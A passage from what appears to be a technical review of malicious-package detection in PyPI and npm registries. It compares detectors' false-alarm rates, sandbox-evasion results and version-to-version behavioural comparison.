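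Even a false-alarm rate of 0.56% may be too high for a registry, because very few new packages are malicious. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial in which a different detector examined 91,949 PyPI packages, or roughly 2,500 a day. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, which is about one in a thousand. At that volume, a rate of 0.56% would produce about 14 false alarms a day, more than five for every malicious package. The detector in the trial had been tuned to a rate of 0.1% and produced about two false alarms a day. A company that checks only the packages it uses can accept a higher rate. A second trial covered 1,596 packages at a large firm with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and staff had to examine an average of only 1.24 false alarms a day.

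Guo and colleagues' comparison of npm detectors shows how badly dynamic analysis can do without a good oracle. When set to run packages and trace their behaviour, Packj caught 95.5% of 6,420 malicious packages but also flagged 4,656 of 7,288 harmless ones, or 64%. GuardDog, which analyses code without running it, caught fewer malicious packages (89.9%), but 97% of its alarms were correct. The harmless packages were popular, and popular packages tend to be large and trigger more false alarms.

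Guo and colleagues attribute such false alarms to the difference between what code can do and what it is for. A malicious package may run a system command to give an attacker control of the computer, while a harmless one may run a command to build itself. A tool that flags every system command will catch nearly all the attacks, but it will also flag many harmless packages. The most accurate detector in the comparison, IntelGuard, gives a language model examples of known malware and has it judge whether the code's behaviour matches the package's stated purpose. It caught 93.8% of the malicious packages, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. However, the package's author writes the stated purpose, so this detector also depends partly on text an attacker can write.

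#### Behaviour that doesn't appear in the sandbox

A package may also do nothing harmful until certain conditions are met. Each run in Vu and colleagues' set-up lasted ten seconds, the system's default, so harmful code that waited for a minute would not have appeared in the record. The XZ Utils backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Other malware checks whether it is in a test environment before doing anything. Guo and colleagues found this among the hardest kinds of evasion to detect. Their results give an average detection rate of 39.5% across the tools, although the paper's introduction gives 51.7%. Many of those tools read code instead of running it, so the average doesn't measure how often malware evades a sandbox.

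Most attackers currently don't try to hide their code's behaviour. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious npm packages, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory checks before publication. If registries ran every package before publishing it, attackers would have a stronger reason to delay their code's malicious behaviour.

Package Analysis also tracks how a package's behaviour changes over time. This is a form of differential testing, with the previous version as the oracle. If an email tool has always contacted one company's server and a new version contacts another, the change is suspicious even if nobody has written down what the tool should do. Koi caught `postmark-mcp` this way. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was active in the first version, since the later versions will behave the same way.
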